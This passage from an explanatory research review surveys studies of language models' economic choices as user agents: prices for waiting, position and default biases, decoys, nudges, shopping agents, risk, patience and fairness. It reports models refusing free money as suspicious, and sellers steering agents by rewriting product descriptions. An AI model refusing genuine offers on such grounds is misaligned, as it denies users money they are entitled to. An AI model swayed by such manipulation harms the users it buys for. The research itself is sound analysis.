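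The irregularities matter more here because some are inconsistent regardless of what an hour is worth. A larger payment for the same wait should never make an offer worse, but DeepSeek broke this rule in the waiting scenario and Llama broke it in the food scenario. Each tended to reject payments of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 while accepting nearby amounts. The models may have reacted to odd wording rather than to the powers of ten themselves. The prompt gave every payment in euros and cents, so €10 would have appeared as "10 euros and 0 cents", and few other amounts on the researchers' logarithmic scale would have been whole euros.

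Every model also turned down or undervalued free money in at least one scenario, in some cases refusing €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When the researchers asked why, models often answered that the offer was suspicious. People distrust free offers too, and outside an experiment this caution can protect users from fraud. But the prompt described no hidden cost, and an agent that reacts this way could turn down a genuine refund.

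Asking the models to reason before answering greatly reduced both problems, but it also changed the prices. Mixtral's price for an hour's wait fell from €7.95 to €0.55, and GPT-4o's fell from €5.32 to €3.23. The point at which models began to accept also became less sharp, so reasoning did not settle what the user's time was worth.

Small changes in wording also shifted the prices. When the user asked for help in the first person, GPT-4o's price for an hour's wait halved to €2.49, while DeepSeek's more than doubled to €4.41. Llama's price was €0.96 in English, but in Chinese it refused every offer up to €1,000. Cedro and colleagues point out that differences in living costs didn't seem to explain the effect of language.

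### Testing a preference in two units

The waiting offers always gave the time in minutes, so a ten-hour wait appeared as 600 minutes. Repeating the same offers in hours would directly test whether a preference survives a change of unit. The other experiments don't test this. Sasaki and colleagues asked which quantity was larger, the prisoner's dilemma study changed the size of the payoffs, and Ford and colleagues changed the question.

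Reusens and colleagues list a change of currency among the robustness checks on their hotel study. This comes closer to testing a change of units, but it is a less clean test than switching from minutes to hours. A price in US dollars may suggest that the guest is American. Conversion also turns round numbers into awkward ones (HK$2,000 is about US$256), and a model may react to the roundness instead of the currency.

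A good test would use payments close to the point where the model starts to accept, run each version many times and compare the resulting prices. If a model's minimum was €8 for a 90-minute wait but €6 for a 1.5-hour wait, the change of unit alone would reduce the user's payment by a quarter.

The researcher would also need to ask the model, in a separate session, to convert 1.5 hours into minutes. A wrong answer, such as "100 minutes", would be a conversion error that a calculator could fix. If the model answers "90 minutes" but still requires a different payment when the unit changes, it either failed to apply the conversion when choosing or has a preference that depends on the unit.

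## Do order, defaults and extra options change what a model picks?

A website can change which option a model picks by reordering the options, preselecting one, or adding or removing others, even if each listing keeps the same words and numbers.

Position bias, for example, can make an agent book whichever of the voco and the Kimpton the site lists first.

A default is the option that takes effect unless the chooser changes it. An agent shows a default effect if, for example, it buys breakfast when the breakfast box on a booking form is already ticked, but doesn't buy it when the box starts empty.

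Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that adding a third option doesn't change the preference between the first two. An agent violates it if it prefers a room at the voco to one at the Kimpton, but switches to that same Kimpton room when the site adds a smaller Kimpton room for $300.

The smaller room is worse than the $281 one in every way, so no guest should want it, but it makes the $281 room look like a good deal. Economists call this the attraction effect. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) traces it to a 1982 paper by Huber and colleagues.

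*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the ratio between the two options' probabilities must also stay the same. That can be too strict. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time, and the bus company then adds an identical blue bus. The commuter might still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. The ratio of driving to taking the red bus would then double, without the commuter having done anything irrational.

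Extra options can also give the agent information. If a site adds ten hotels like the Kimpton at $400 each, the agent learns that $281 is a good price for the area and may reasonably switch. A clean test therefore adds an option that is worse than both original options and reveals nothing new about them.

### Twelve models choose between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster ran such a test, along with five others, in their July 2026 study of twelve models. Seven were open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The others were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each prompt described investment portfolios by their expected annual return, from 2% to 18%, and its standard deviation, from 10% to 55%. A higher standard deviation means that returns typically stray further from the average, which makes the portfolio riskier. The models had to answer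 with a single letter, without reasoning first.

A score of 1 is perfect on every test.

| Test | What the model should do | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the listed letters | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Treat two identical portfolios alike | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Favour A over C if it favours A over B and B over C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
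| Continuity | Pass through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 for all |
| Independence | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third one appears | 0.122 to 0.920 |

All twelve models favoured the better portfolio whenever one beat the other on both return and risk. They also ranked portfolios coherently, with eleven scoring at least 0.957 on transitivity. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857, meaning that about one in seven of the chains tested formed a cycle.

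Order was a much bigger problem. When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, meaning they chose the same letter more than 95% of the time. Buchanan and Foster argue that this has no economic consequence because the investor gets the same portfolio either way, but their appendix shows that position also matters when the portfolios differ. Among the open-weight models, position decided 14% of choices between a higher return and a lower risk and, as mentioned earlier, 42% of near-ties.

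The models also did badly when a worse third portfolio appeared. The independence score is 2/(1 + f), where f is the factor by which the odds between the original two portfolios change. Llama 3.1 8B scored best, at 0.920, which means the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2. Gemma 4 31B scored worst, at 0.122, a factor of about 15.

### A stable ranking with an unstable strength

Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of portfolios is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not. As with rewording, a shift in the odds tends to reverse a choice only when the model is close to indifferent, so a user who sees only the final choice will often miss the shift.

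This is why a model can pass tests of dominance and transitivity and still be easy to sway. Many of those tests use pairs with a clear winner, but the decisions users leave to agents are often close.

But a low independence score doesn't necessarily mean that many choices changed. If the favoured portfolio's share falls from 99.9% to 99%, the odds change by a factor of ten and the score is 0.18. If it falls from 55% to 50%, far more choices change, but the score is 0.90. Models with stronger preferences can therefore score worse even when the same share of choices changes. Gemma 4 responded more strongly to return and risk than any other model in the study, which may partly explain its score.

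Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position also makes a model sensitive to extra options. Position can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 2 9B treated identical portfolios fairly evenly (0.797) but scored only 0.327 on independence.

Extra options can also affect which software tool an agent chooses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) covers decision models, which score each listed option instead of writing text. It cites work by Rajput and colleagues in which adding a decoy shifted the existing options' scores by 3% to 12%. Adding a tool to such a system could therefore change which of the old tools it picks, even for requests unrelated to the new one.

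### Measuring and changing a model's attitude to risk

Buchanan and Foster also estimated how much each model dislikes risk. They assumed that a portfolio's utility is:

U = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return and σ is the standard deviation, both in percent. A positive β means the model is risk-averse. All twelve estimates were positive, from 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B.

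The difference is large enough to change which portfolio a model picks. A portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation has higher utility than one with a 6% return and a 10% standard deviation if β is below about 0.0046. By these estimates, Qwen would tend to choose the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one.

For some models, estimated risk aversion (β) depended heavily on the wording of the question. Llama 3.1 8B's β was 0.0091 with the standard question, 0.0058 with a neutral rewording and 0.0002 when the same figures appeared in a compact list. It looked cautious in the first format and almost indifferent to risk in the last. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across all three, so a single estimate describes its risk aversion much better than it describes Llama's.

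The researchers then tried to give Llama 3.1 8B a chosen attitude to risk by fine-tuning it, which means training it further to adjust its weights. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the odds implied by a chosen value of β and trained the model to match them. One version aimed for a β of 0.0001, which is almost indifferent to risk, and the other for 0.0045. On pairs not used in training, the estimated values of β were 0.00009 and 0.0046, respectively.

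Training a model to have a particular risk attitude didn't automatically fix the other problems. An earlier version of the near-indifferent model, trained without most of the extra penalties for inconsistency, scored only 0.36 on independence. The final version, trained with penalties for position bias and for reacting to a worse third option, scored 0.95. The more cautious model scored 0.80, below Llama's score of 0.92 before any fine-tuning.

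Position bias grew in four small open-weight models when they were asked for an explanation before the choice, and in Qwen 3 8B it also changed direction. For Llama 3.1 8B, coming first multiplied an option's odds of being chosen by about 1.2 without reasoning and by about 14 with it. These are small models prompted to explain themselves, so the result is weak evidence about recent models trained to reason.

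### Nudges when information costs points

A nudge is a change in presentation that steers a choice without removing any option. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a game that psychologists had already run with people.

The player must choose one of several baskets, each holding different numbers of several prizes. The player knows how many points each prize is worth but not how many of each prize a basket holds. Uncovering one of these numbers usually deducts two points, so a good player uncovers enough to find a valuable basket without losing too many points on the search. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose without uncovering any numbers, while GPT-4o mini often uncovered far too many.

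In some rounds, the game offered the basket with the most prizes in total as a default. People ended up with that basket 88% of the time when it was the default and 51% when it wasn't. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku took the default almost every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro took it about as often as people did.

Accepting the default was usually a good decision. GPT-4o's average earnings rose from 163 points to 180, while people's rose from 161 to 175. The best possible average was 184. Responding strongly to a default isn't necessarily a mistake if the default is good, but the agent then depends on whoever sets the default.

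Early suggestions did more harm. Before the player had uncovered anything, the game recommended a randomly chosen basket and revealed its largest number. People took the suggestion 37% of the time, while the models took it 62% to 99% of the time. GPT-4o earned 171 points without suggestions, about the same as people. With early suggestions, people earned 172, but no model averaged more than 159.

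Some models were less suggestible than people in some versions of the game. When the suggestion came after the player had already chosen, people switched 34% of the time, but Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only 13% of the time and o3-mini 15%. In another version, the game charged less to uncover information about one prize, and most models looked there first less often than people did. But people responded much less to the discount when the information was of little use, while the models responded anyway.

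Step-by-step reasoning made o3-mini search more like people do in the suggestion game, but it barely changed how much information most models uncovered. Showing the models twelve games that people had played helped some of them more, particularly GPT-4o. Neither method removed the sensitivity to nudges. All eight models are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents.

### Shopping agents and the order of products

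*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), by Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, tested these effects with realistic products in a mock online shop. The researchers showed three models eight products in two rows of four and asked for a good choice for a typical person. They shuffled the positions and randomly varied the prices, ratings, review counts and badges, so that better products being at the top couldn't explain any effect of position.

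All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the left-hand column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side. Claude would choose a product in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time, and about five times as often if it were in the middle of the top row.

The table shows how moving a product to the top row affected the model's choices, and how badges affected a product that the model would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

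| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price increase that a move to the top row would offset | about 100% | about 100% | 17% |
| Chance of choice with an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Chance of choice with a "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Some of these responses are reasonable. A platform's endorsement may reflect real quality, and a sponsored label shows only that somebody paid. Position can also be informative on a site that lists the most relevant products first. But telling the models to ignore position barely reduced its effect, so they failed to follow the instruction. The effect also persisted when the models received a plain text list instead of a picture of the page.

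Being first can be worth much less when the agent compares only two products. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), AI shoppers chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and about 65% of the time when the products were otherwise similar. For models that responded to price, being first offset a price difference of at most 3.2%. For GPT-4o mini it offset 14%, and for Llama 3.1 8B more than 80%. A model can therefore choose the first of two equally priced products almost every time and still switch to the second for a small discount.

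*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also found that order matters more when the options are closely matched. In more than 80,000 trials, 17 models chose between pairs of products shown on separate web pages. Viewing a product first changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's chance of choosing it by only 2 percentage points when prices and ratings differed, but lowered it by 47 points when both matched. On matched products, ten of the 17 models shifted by more than 20 points, most of them towards the product they saw second. GPT-5 and o3 shifted by about 5 points or less, which could be random variation.

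The researchers also added short messages such as "This product is a best seller!" to one of the two pages. On average, a message raised GPT-5's chance of choosing the product by 13 points when prices and ratings differed and by 53 points when they matched. The effect on 30 human participants was about 10 points, but they saw only the pairs that differed. Following an endorsement is reasonable when nothing else separates two products, so the 53-point increase isn't clear evidence of a bias. The messages had almost no effect on the models when the prompt described a user who distrusts experts.

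### First offers and longer lists

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for an order. When the search results listed three identical businesses in different orders, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed little position bias, but the small model Qwen3 4B chose the last business listed 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

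The order in which offers arrived mattered far more. Depending on the model and the market, agents accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and the third almost never. Even in its most balanced result, GPT-4.1 accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. The agents' instructions were to find the lowest price. Taking the first acceptable offer saves time, but an agent that doesn't wait can't know whether a cheaper one is coming.

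This may help explain why longer lists led to worse purchases. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit (the value of what they received minus what they paid) fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 running with minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early offers. Longer lists didn't make the search more thorough, because most models contacted only a small share of the businesses however many they saw.

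### Who can exploit these effects?

The platform has the most control, because it decides the order of the results, the badges, the defaults and which products appear together. It could steer agents towards products that earn it a higher commission without changing any price or description. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates buyers that give position more weight than either quality or price. Its bias figures are assumptions based on earlier experiments, so the simulation can illustrate the risk but can't show how large it is.

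Sellers control less, but they write their own descriptions. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing features, the product's share of purchases rose by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Three quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, while the most successful added 24 points. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) also found that adding several kinds of praise to a software tool's description made two small models choose it 43 to 44 percentage points more often. The agents gave no extra weight to claims they could have checked.

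In a market like the one Bansal and colleagues simulated, a business could also gain more by replying faster than by improving its offer. Such effects can occur even if the agent's preferences don't form a cycle, as long as its choice is close enough for a small influence to decide it.

The biases differ between models and can change when a developer updates one, so sellers can't rely on one trick for every agent. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top row. The update could therefore have changed which product a customer received for the same request in the same shop.

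## Which biases run through models' decisions about risk, time and other people?

A bias is a consistent tendency to favor one kind of option, while an inconsistency is a change of choice without a good reason. Suppose an AI travel agent always books the refundable room, even when it costs $60 more and the user would pay only $10 for the flexibility. The user can notice this and correct it with an instruction. If the agent books the refundable room on some trips and not on others, with no pattern, the user has no consistent error to correct.

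Some biases also cause inconsistency, because they favour a feature of the question's wording. If a model leans towards the word "no", its answer to a given question is predictable, but rewording the question so that "no" means the opposite will reverse its decision. A bias towards an outcome, such as a safe investment or an equal split, should survive rewording.

### Risk

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people and with an imaginary agent that always picks the option with the highest average payoff. They used three pairs of gambles:

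| Option A | Average | Option B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | $33.00 | 34% chance of $96 | $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $4,000 | $3,500 for certain | $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | $0.70 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.80 |

Each pair also had a version in which the amounts were losses. The researchers varied the order of the options and the kind of explanation they asked for, and gave each model each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.

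The models fell into two groups. The choices of the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of the payoff maximiser. The choices of conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, correlated with them at below 0.5. Neither group chose much like people. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, but its choices correlated at only 0.42 with the human answers.

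Reasoning models made nearly the same choices whichever option came first, while conversational models often switched. The reasoning models' preference for the higher average payoff is therefore predictable enough for a user to plan around. That preference doesn't always match the user's, since many people would sensibly take a certain $3,500 over an 80% chance of $5,000. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio tests, by contrast, all twelve models leaned towards caution when they answered without reasoning.

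Ge and colleagues' finding that gain or loss framing didn't affect reasoning models is weak evidence about rewording. Their loss versions change the outcomes as well as the words, because losing $3,500 isn't another description of winning it. Their score is highest when a model reverses its choice between the two versions, as a payoff maximiser would, and lowest when it takes the certain amount both times, even if it is simply being cautious. These limitations may help explain why GPT-5, a reasoning model, was still sensitive to wording in Zhang and colleagues' advice experiment. In a test that kept the outcomes the same, Chandramouli and Gernand found framing gaps of 27 to 79 percentage points for six models, compared with 19 points among students who had read little about the options.

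### Learning the odds from past results

An agent often has to judge a risk from a record of past results, such as a list of late and punctual flights, instead of a stated probability. Ge and colleagues tested this by replacing each gamble's description with a history of 20 or 100 payoffs drawn from it.

When shown histories, the conversational models changed their choices a lot, moving away from the payoff maximiser and towards the human answers. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little and Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat more, but most of the smaller open reasoning models changed a lot. People, by contrast, chose more like the payoff maximiser when they saw histories.

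Some of this change may be reasonable, because a short history gives less information than a description. In the first pair, Option A is better by 36 cents on average, but Option B would look better in nearly half of all 20-payoff histories. Many models chose more like the payoff maximiser with 100 payoffs than with 20. A conversational agent could still make a different decision about the same flight depending on whether the website lists past delays or summarises them as a percentage.

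### A graded measure of expected utility

The payoff maximiser is a strict standard because any caution counts as an error. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proposes a measure that allows an agent its own beliefs about the odds and its own values. An option's subjective expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent believes each one to be. The measure, α, describes how closely the agent's choices follow subjective expected utility. Helzner calculates choice probabilities with the softmax rule, using expected utility as each option's score and α in place of 1/T, where T is the temperature.

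At α = 0 the agent picks at random, and as α grows it gets closer to always picking the option with the highest utility. If one of two options is better by 0.1 in utility, an agent with α = 10 picks it 73% of the time, and one with α = 50 picks it 99% of the time. A cautious agent and a risk-taking one can both have a high α, because α measures the noise in an agent's choices separately from any bias in its values.

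Helzner tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using insurance claims and bets on urns whose contents were partly unknown. Raising the sampling temperature should make choices noisier and so lower α. Helzner found a clear effect of temperature in two of the four combinations of model and task, and too little evidence of one in the other two.

With realistic amounts of data, an agent's choices under uncertainty barely separate its beliefs from its utilities, which seriously limits what the method can show about the agent's values. A model that keeps referring claims for investigation may assign a high probability to fraud, or it may treat missed fraud as very bad. Helzner also warns that the results don't support ranking one model as more rational than another.

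### Time

An agent may have to choose between a smaller amount now and a larger amount later, such as an immediate refund or a bigger travel voucher. *EconEvals* (2025) has models choose for a user between $100 now and various larger sums later. It calculates an implied interest rate only for models whose choices are consistent enough, because a rate fitted to erratic choices would predict little.

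Psychologists have found several patterns in how people make such choices. In the table, the dollar amounts for the magnitude and sign effects follow test items in *CogBench* (2024), and the hidden-zero example comes from *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025). The last column gives the results of *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations*.

| Pattern in people | Example | Found in models? |
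|---|---|---|
| Magnitude effect: more patience for larger sums | Waiting a year for $5,500 instead of $5,000 now, but not for $550 instead of $500 | Yes |
| Sign effect: delay reduces the value of gains more than the pain of losses | Taking $500 now over $550 in a year, but also paying $500 now to avoid paying $550 in a year | Yes |
| Hidden-zero effect: more patience when the prompt spells out the zero | Switching from "£100 today" to £120 in 25 weeks when the first offer becomes "£100 today and £0 in 25 weeks" | Yes |
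| Decimal effect: more patience when amounts include odd cents | Waiting more readily when the sums look like $25.12 than when they look like $25.00 | No |
| Hyperbolic discounting: steep impatience about the near future only | Taking $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 | No |

The magnitude and sign effects aren't necessarily mistakes. Waiting a year may be worth the trouble for an extra $500 but not for an extra $50. *A general theory of intertemporal decision-making and the perception of time* (2013) derives both effects from a model in which the decision maker takes its past rate of reward into account. The hidden-zero effect is harder to defend, because the extra words add no information. In people, it also depends on which offer is reworded, since adding "£0 today" to the later offer has no effect.

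Models did better than people at avoiding hyperbolic discounting, which can reverse a choice as the options get closer. A hyperbolic discounter values an amount A delayed by t days at A/(1 + kt). With k = 0.2, it values $110 tomorrow at $91.67, so it takes $100 today. But 30 days earlier, it values the same two options at $15.28 and $14.29, so it plans to wait for the $110. Models discounted exponentially, with each day of delay removing the same fraction of the value. Delaying both options by 30 days then reduces their values by the same proportion and can't reverse the choice.

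That orderly result doesn't hold for every model. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) expected models to be more likely to wait when the extra money was larger and less likely when the delay was longer. Most of the models tested, including several that reason before answering, didn't follow this pattern, so a single discount rate would describe them badly.

### Patience in a job search

The Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tested models' patience over a series of decisions. A model played an unemployed worker who receives a benefit and one job offer each day. Accepting an offer ends the search and fixes the wage for life, and the worker has a small chance of dying each day. The prompt included the spread of wages and an instruction to maximise lifetime income. A more patient worker should hold out for a higher wage, so the lowest wage a model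 accepts gives an estimate of its patience.

Before estimating patience, the researchers checked whether the models' choices made sense. A worker with this goal should never accept a wage below the benefit, because rejecting every offer would pay more. Nearly all the models accepted such a wage at least occasionally. Larger models generally made this mistake less often, but the two reasoning versions of Phi 4 made it more often than the ordinary version.

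Cook and colleagues conclude that the models' patience was more fragile than the preferences they showed in simpler one-off games. All the models were open-weight and most had between 7 and 27 billion parameters, so the strongest agents may not fail in the same way. Still, one-off choices between two sums may not reliably predict what an agent will do in a long search.

### Sharing money

In the same paper's version of the dictator game, Player A offers Player B a share of a pot. If B accepts, they split the money as offered. If B refuses, A keeps everything, so a selfish Player A should offer nothing.

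Most models offered much more than that, but several changed their offers depending on the point of view. The table shows the estimated offer as a share of the pot when the model advised Player A, when it played as Player A in a game described in the third person, and when it played directly against the user.

| Model | Advises A | Takes A's role | Plays against the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
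| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |

Gemma, Phi and OLMo each lean fairly steadily, but in different directions. Scout's change is easy to justify if an adviser's job is to make money for the client. Mistral's offers of 51% to an imaginary Player B and 29% to the user are harder to justify. The size of the pot barely affected any model's offer.

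To measure dislike of inequality, Cook and colleagues fitted a formula based on work by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If A offers a share p of no more than half, the value to A is:

v = (1 − p) − a × (1 − 2p)

The first term is the share A keeps, and a measures how much A dislikes getting more than B. Raising p by one percentage point reduces A's share by one point but narrows the gap between the players by two, so A gains from sharing equally whenever a is above 0.5. A separate term covers offers above half.

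The paper reports its estimates of *a* as logarithms. Converted back, they range from about 1.5 for Phi 4 to 3.7 for OLMo 2, except for Maverick's, which is far lower at 0.17. The researchers' comparison figure for humans is about 0.42. Gemma never offered anything, so the method couldn't produce an estimate for it. Most of these models therefore seem to dislike inequality more than people do, but no money changed hands, so generosity cost them nothing.

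Cook and colleagues then disguised the game as a currency trade. A trader holds a position worth $100,000 and can offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. The trader's payoffs match Player A's, but offers fell towards zero, reaching exactly zero for the two Llama 4 models.

The new story changes who receives the money and what each side can expect. People also share a windfall more readily than they give discounts to banks, and for good reason. The shift therefore doesn't show that the models were inconsistent, though the researchers take it as evidence that the models' fairness is easy to change. Given this shift, a fairness score from the dictator game is a poor guide to how an agent will negotiate.

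### Moral advice

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) identified two biases that matter for any agent deciding whether to intervene. Omission bias is a preference for doing nothing, even when this leads to opposite outcomes in two versions of a dilemma. Yes–no bias is a tendency to favour one of those two answers regardless of what it means in the question.

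*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four experiments. In the first, researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. Compared with 285 people, the models favoured inaction more in the dilemmas and were more altruistic in the group problems. They also leaned towards answering "no", which people did not. The biases towards inaction and "no" persisted when the researchers rewrote the dilemmas and when they used everyday disputes from Reddit.

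*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger test to separate a preference for inaction from a preference for an outcome. It contains 218 dilemmas, each written in two versions. In the first version of one dilemma, a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if asked. In the second, the friend will do it unless stopped. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second.

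| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

The smaller Gemma and Llama models favoured the same outcome no more often than they would have by tossing a coin for each answer (50% of the time). Their answers were far from random, though, since they chose inaction both times at least about ten times as often as they chose action both times. In each family, the larger model had less omission bias.

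These rates have two caveats. Lee and colleagues deliberately selected dilemmas on which moral theories conflict, and the average omission bias was 30% on these but 17% on a random sample of all their dilemmas. Inaction always meant answering "no", so a model that favoured that word would get the same score as one that preferred not to act. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models also leaned towards "no" outside moral dilemmas, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing.

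Huang found that some models lean towards "no" and others towards agreeing with whatever the question proposes, so correcting every model in the same direction wouldn't work. Unstable answers can also be mistaken for a moral view. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers, and they reject earlier conclusions about what those models valued.

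### Larger models and human-like preferences

In the working paper *Behavioral Economics of AI* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2026), Bini, Cong and colleagues looked for a trend in biases across generations of models. They gave twelve GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models 16 questions from classic psychology experiments, 100 times each. Six questions tested preferences and ten tested beliefs, such as whether a model ignores base rates when it estimates a probability.

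In one preference question, the model first receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. It then receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both cases, the safe option leaves $1,500 and the gamble leaves $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the safe option in the first case and the gamble in the second.

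Newer and larger models gave more human-like answers to the preference questions. Most of Claude 2's answers were human-like on one of the six questions, compared with three for the small Claude 3 Haiku and four for the large Claude 3 Opus. On the belief questions, newer and larger models instead gave more correct answers. Most of Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers were correct on two of the ten questions, compared with five for the small Gemini 1.5 Flash and all ten for the large Gemini 1.5 Pro.

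Two other tasks gave similar results. When forecasting a series of numbers, smaller models expected past movements to persist for too long, while larger models came close to the true pattern. But when deciding how much to invest after seeing a share-price graph, larger models were more influenced than smaller ones by whatever stood out visually, a bias people also show.

The two kinds of question do differ, but six preference questions are few to base a trend on. Bini and colleagues also code answers strictly. If a model takes the gamble in both cases above, they count its answer as neither rational nor human-like, even though its choices are perfectly consistent. The models they tested date from before reasoning models became common. Among the later models that Ge and colleagues tested, the reasoning models chose least like people, which shows that more advanced models don't necessarily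 make more human choices.

### Where the biases come from

One explanation is that models imitate human text. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, stress that models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns in their training data. These patterns can be associations between words as well as decisions people made. The study of framing in time choices found that, in the numerical representations models use for words, large sums of money are closer than small sums to words about delay and the future. A large sum might therefore make a model more likely to choose to wait simply because of the words that usually appear near such sums in ordinary writing. However, imitation can't easily explain the lean towards "no", because people don't share it.

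Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, is a more likely explanation for that bias. In the last experiment by Cheung and colleagues, the chat version of Llama 3.1 showed strong omission and yes–no biases. The version without post-training didn't, and neither did Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on data from psychology experiments. The comparison is direct but covers only one model family.

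The type of post-training matters too. Ge and colleagues found that the mathematical version of Qwen2.5 7B chose much more like the payoff maximiser than the general version did. Moral choices may shift in a similar way. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked 1,000 times whether to push a man off a footbridge to save others from a runaway trolley. GPT-4o never answered yes, while the reasoning model o1-mini did 40% of the time. The two models differ in more than their reasoning, so reasoning may not explain the gap, and a test with one wording of one dilemma can't show how general the shift is.

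Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human-like. Ge and colleagues' results offer little support for this, since neither preference training nor later reinforcement learning systematically changed how OLMo 3 models chose between gambles.

A model may also recognise a famous experiment and repeat what it has read about it. One model in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) justified its choices by mentioning hyperbolic discounting. In the dictator game, Phi 4 defended an offer of 40% by noting that people usually accept offers of 40% to 50%. That reasoning is sensible in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but irrelevant in this game, where a refusal gives Player A the whole pot. Some of the models' apparent dislike of inequality may therefore come from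 confusing the two games. Cook and colleagues think their currency story worked partly because it steered models away from this literature.

A model that drew on its training text could easily discount exponentially and show no decimal effect, because exponential discounting is the standard formula in economics textbooks and the decimal effect is obscure. This weakens the argument against recall in the study of time choices, which is that models repeating published findings should also discount hyperbolically and show the decimal effect.

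If models are recalling well-known experiments, the laboratory results would apply less to working agents. A request to book a hotel or negotiate a refund doesn't resemble those experiments, so an agent may show a different bias there, or none.

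## Do a model's separate choices fit one set of values?

A model can answer every question the same way each time and still have preferences that contradict one another. The basic requirement of coherence is transitivity, so an agent that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The agent's preferences in the earlier hotel example broke this rule by forming a cycle, which made it vulnerable to what economists call a money pump. It could pay $1 to swap a room in Queens for the Kimpton, $1 to swap that for the voco and $1 to swap back to Queens. It would then have the room it started with and $3 less.

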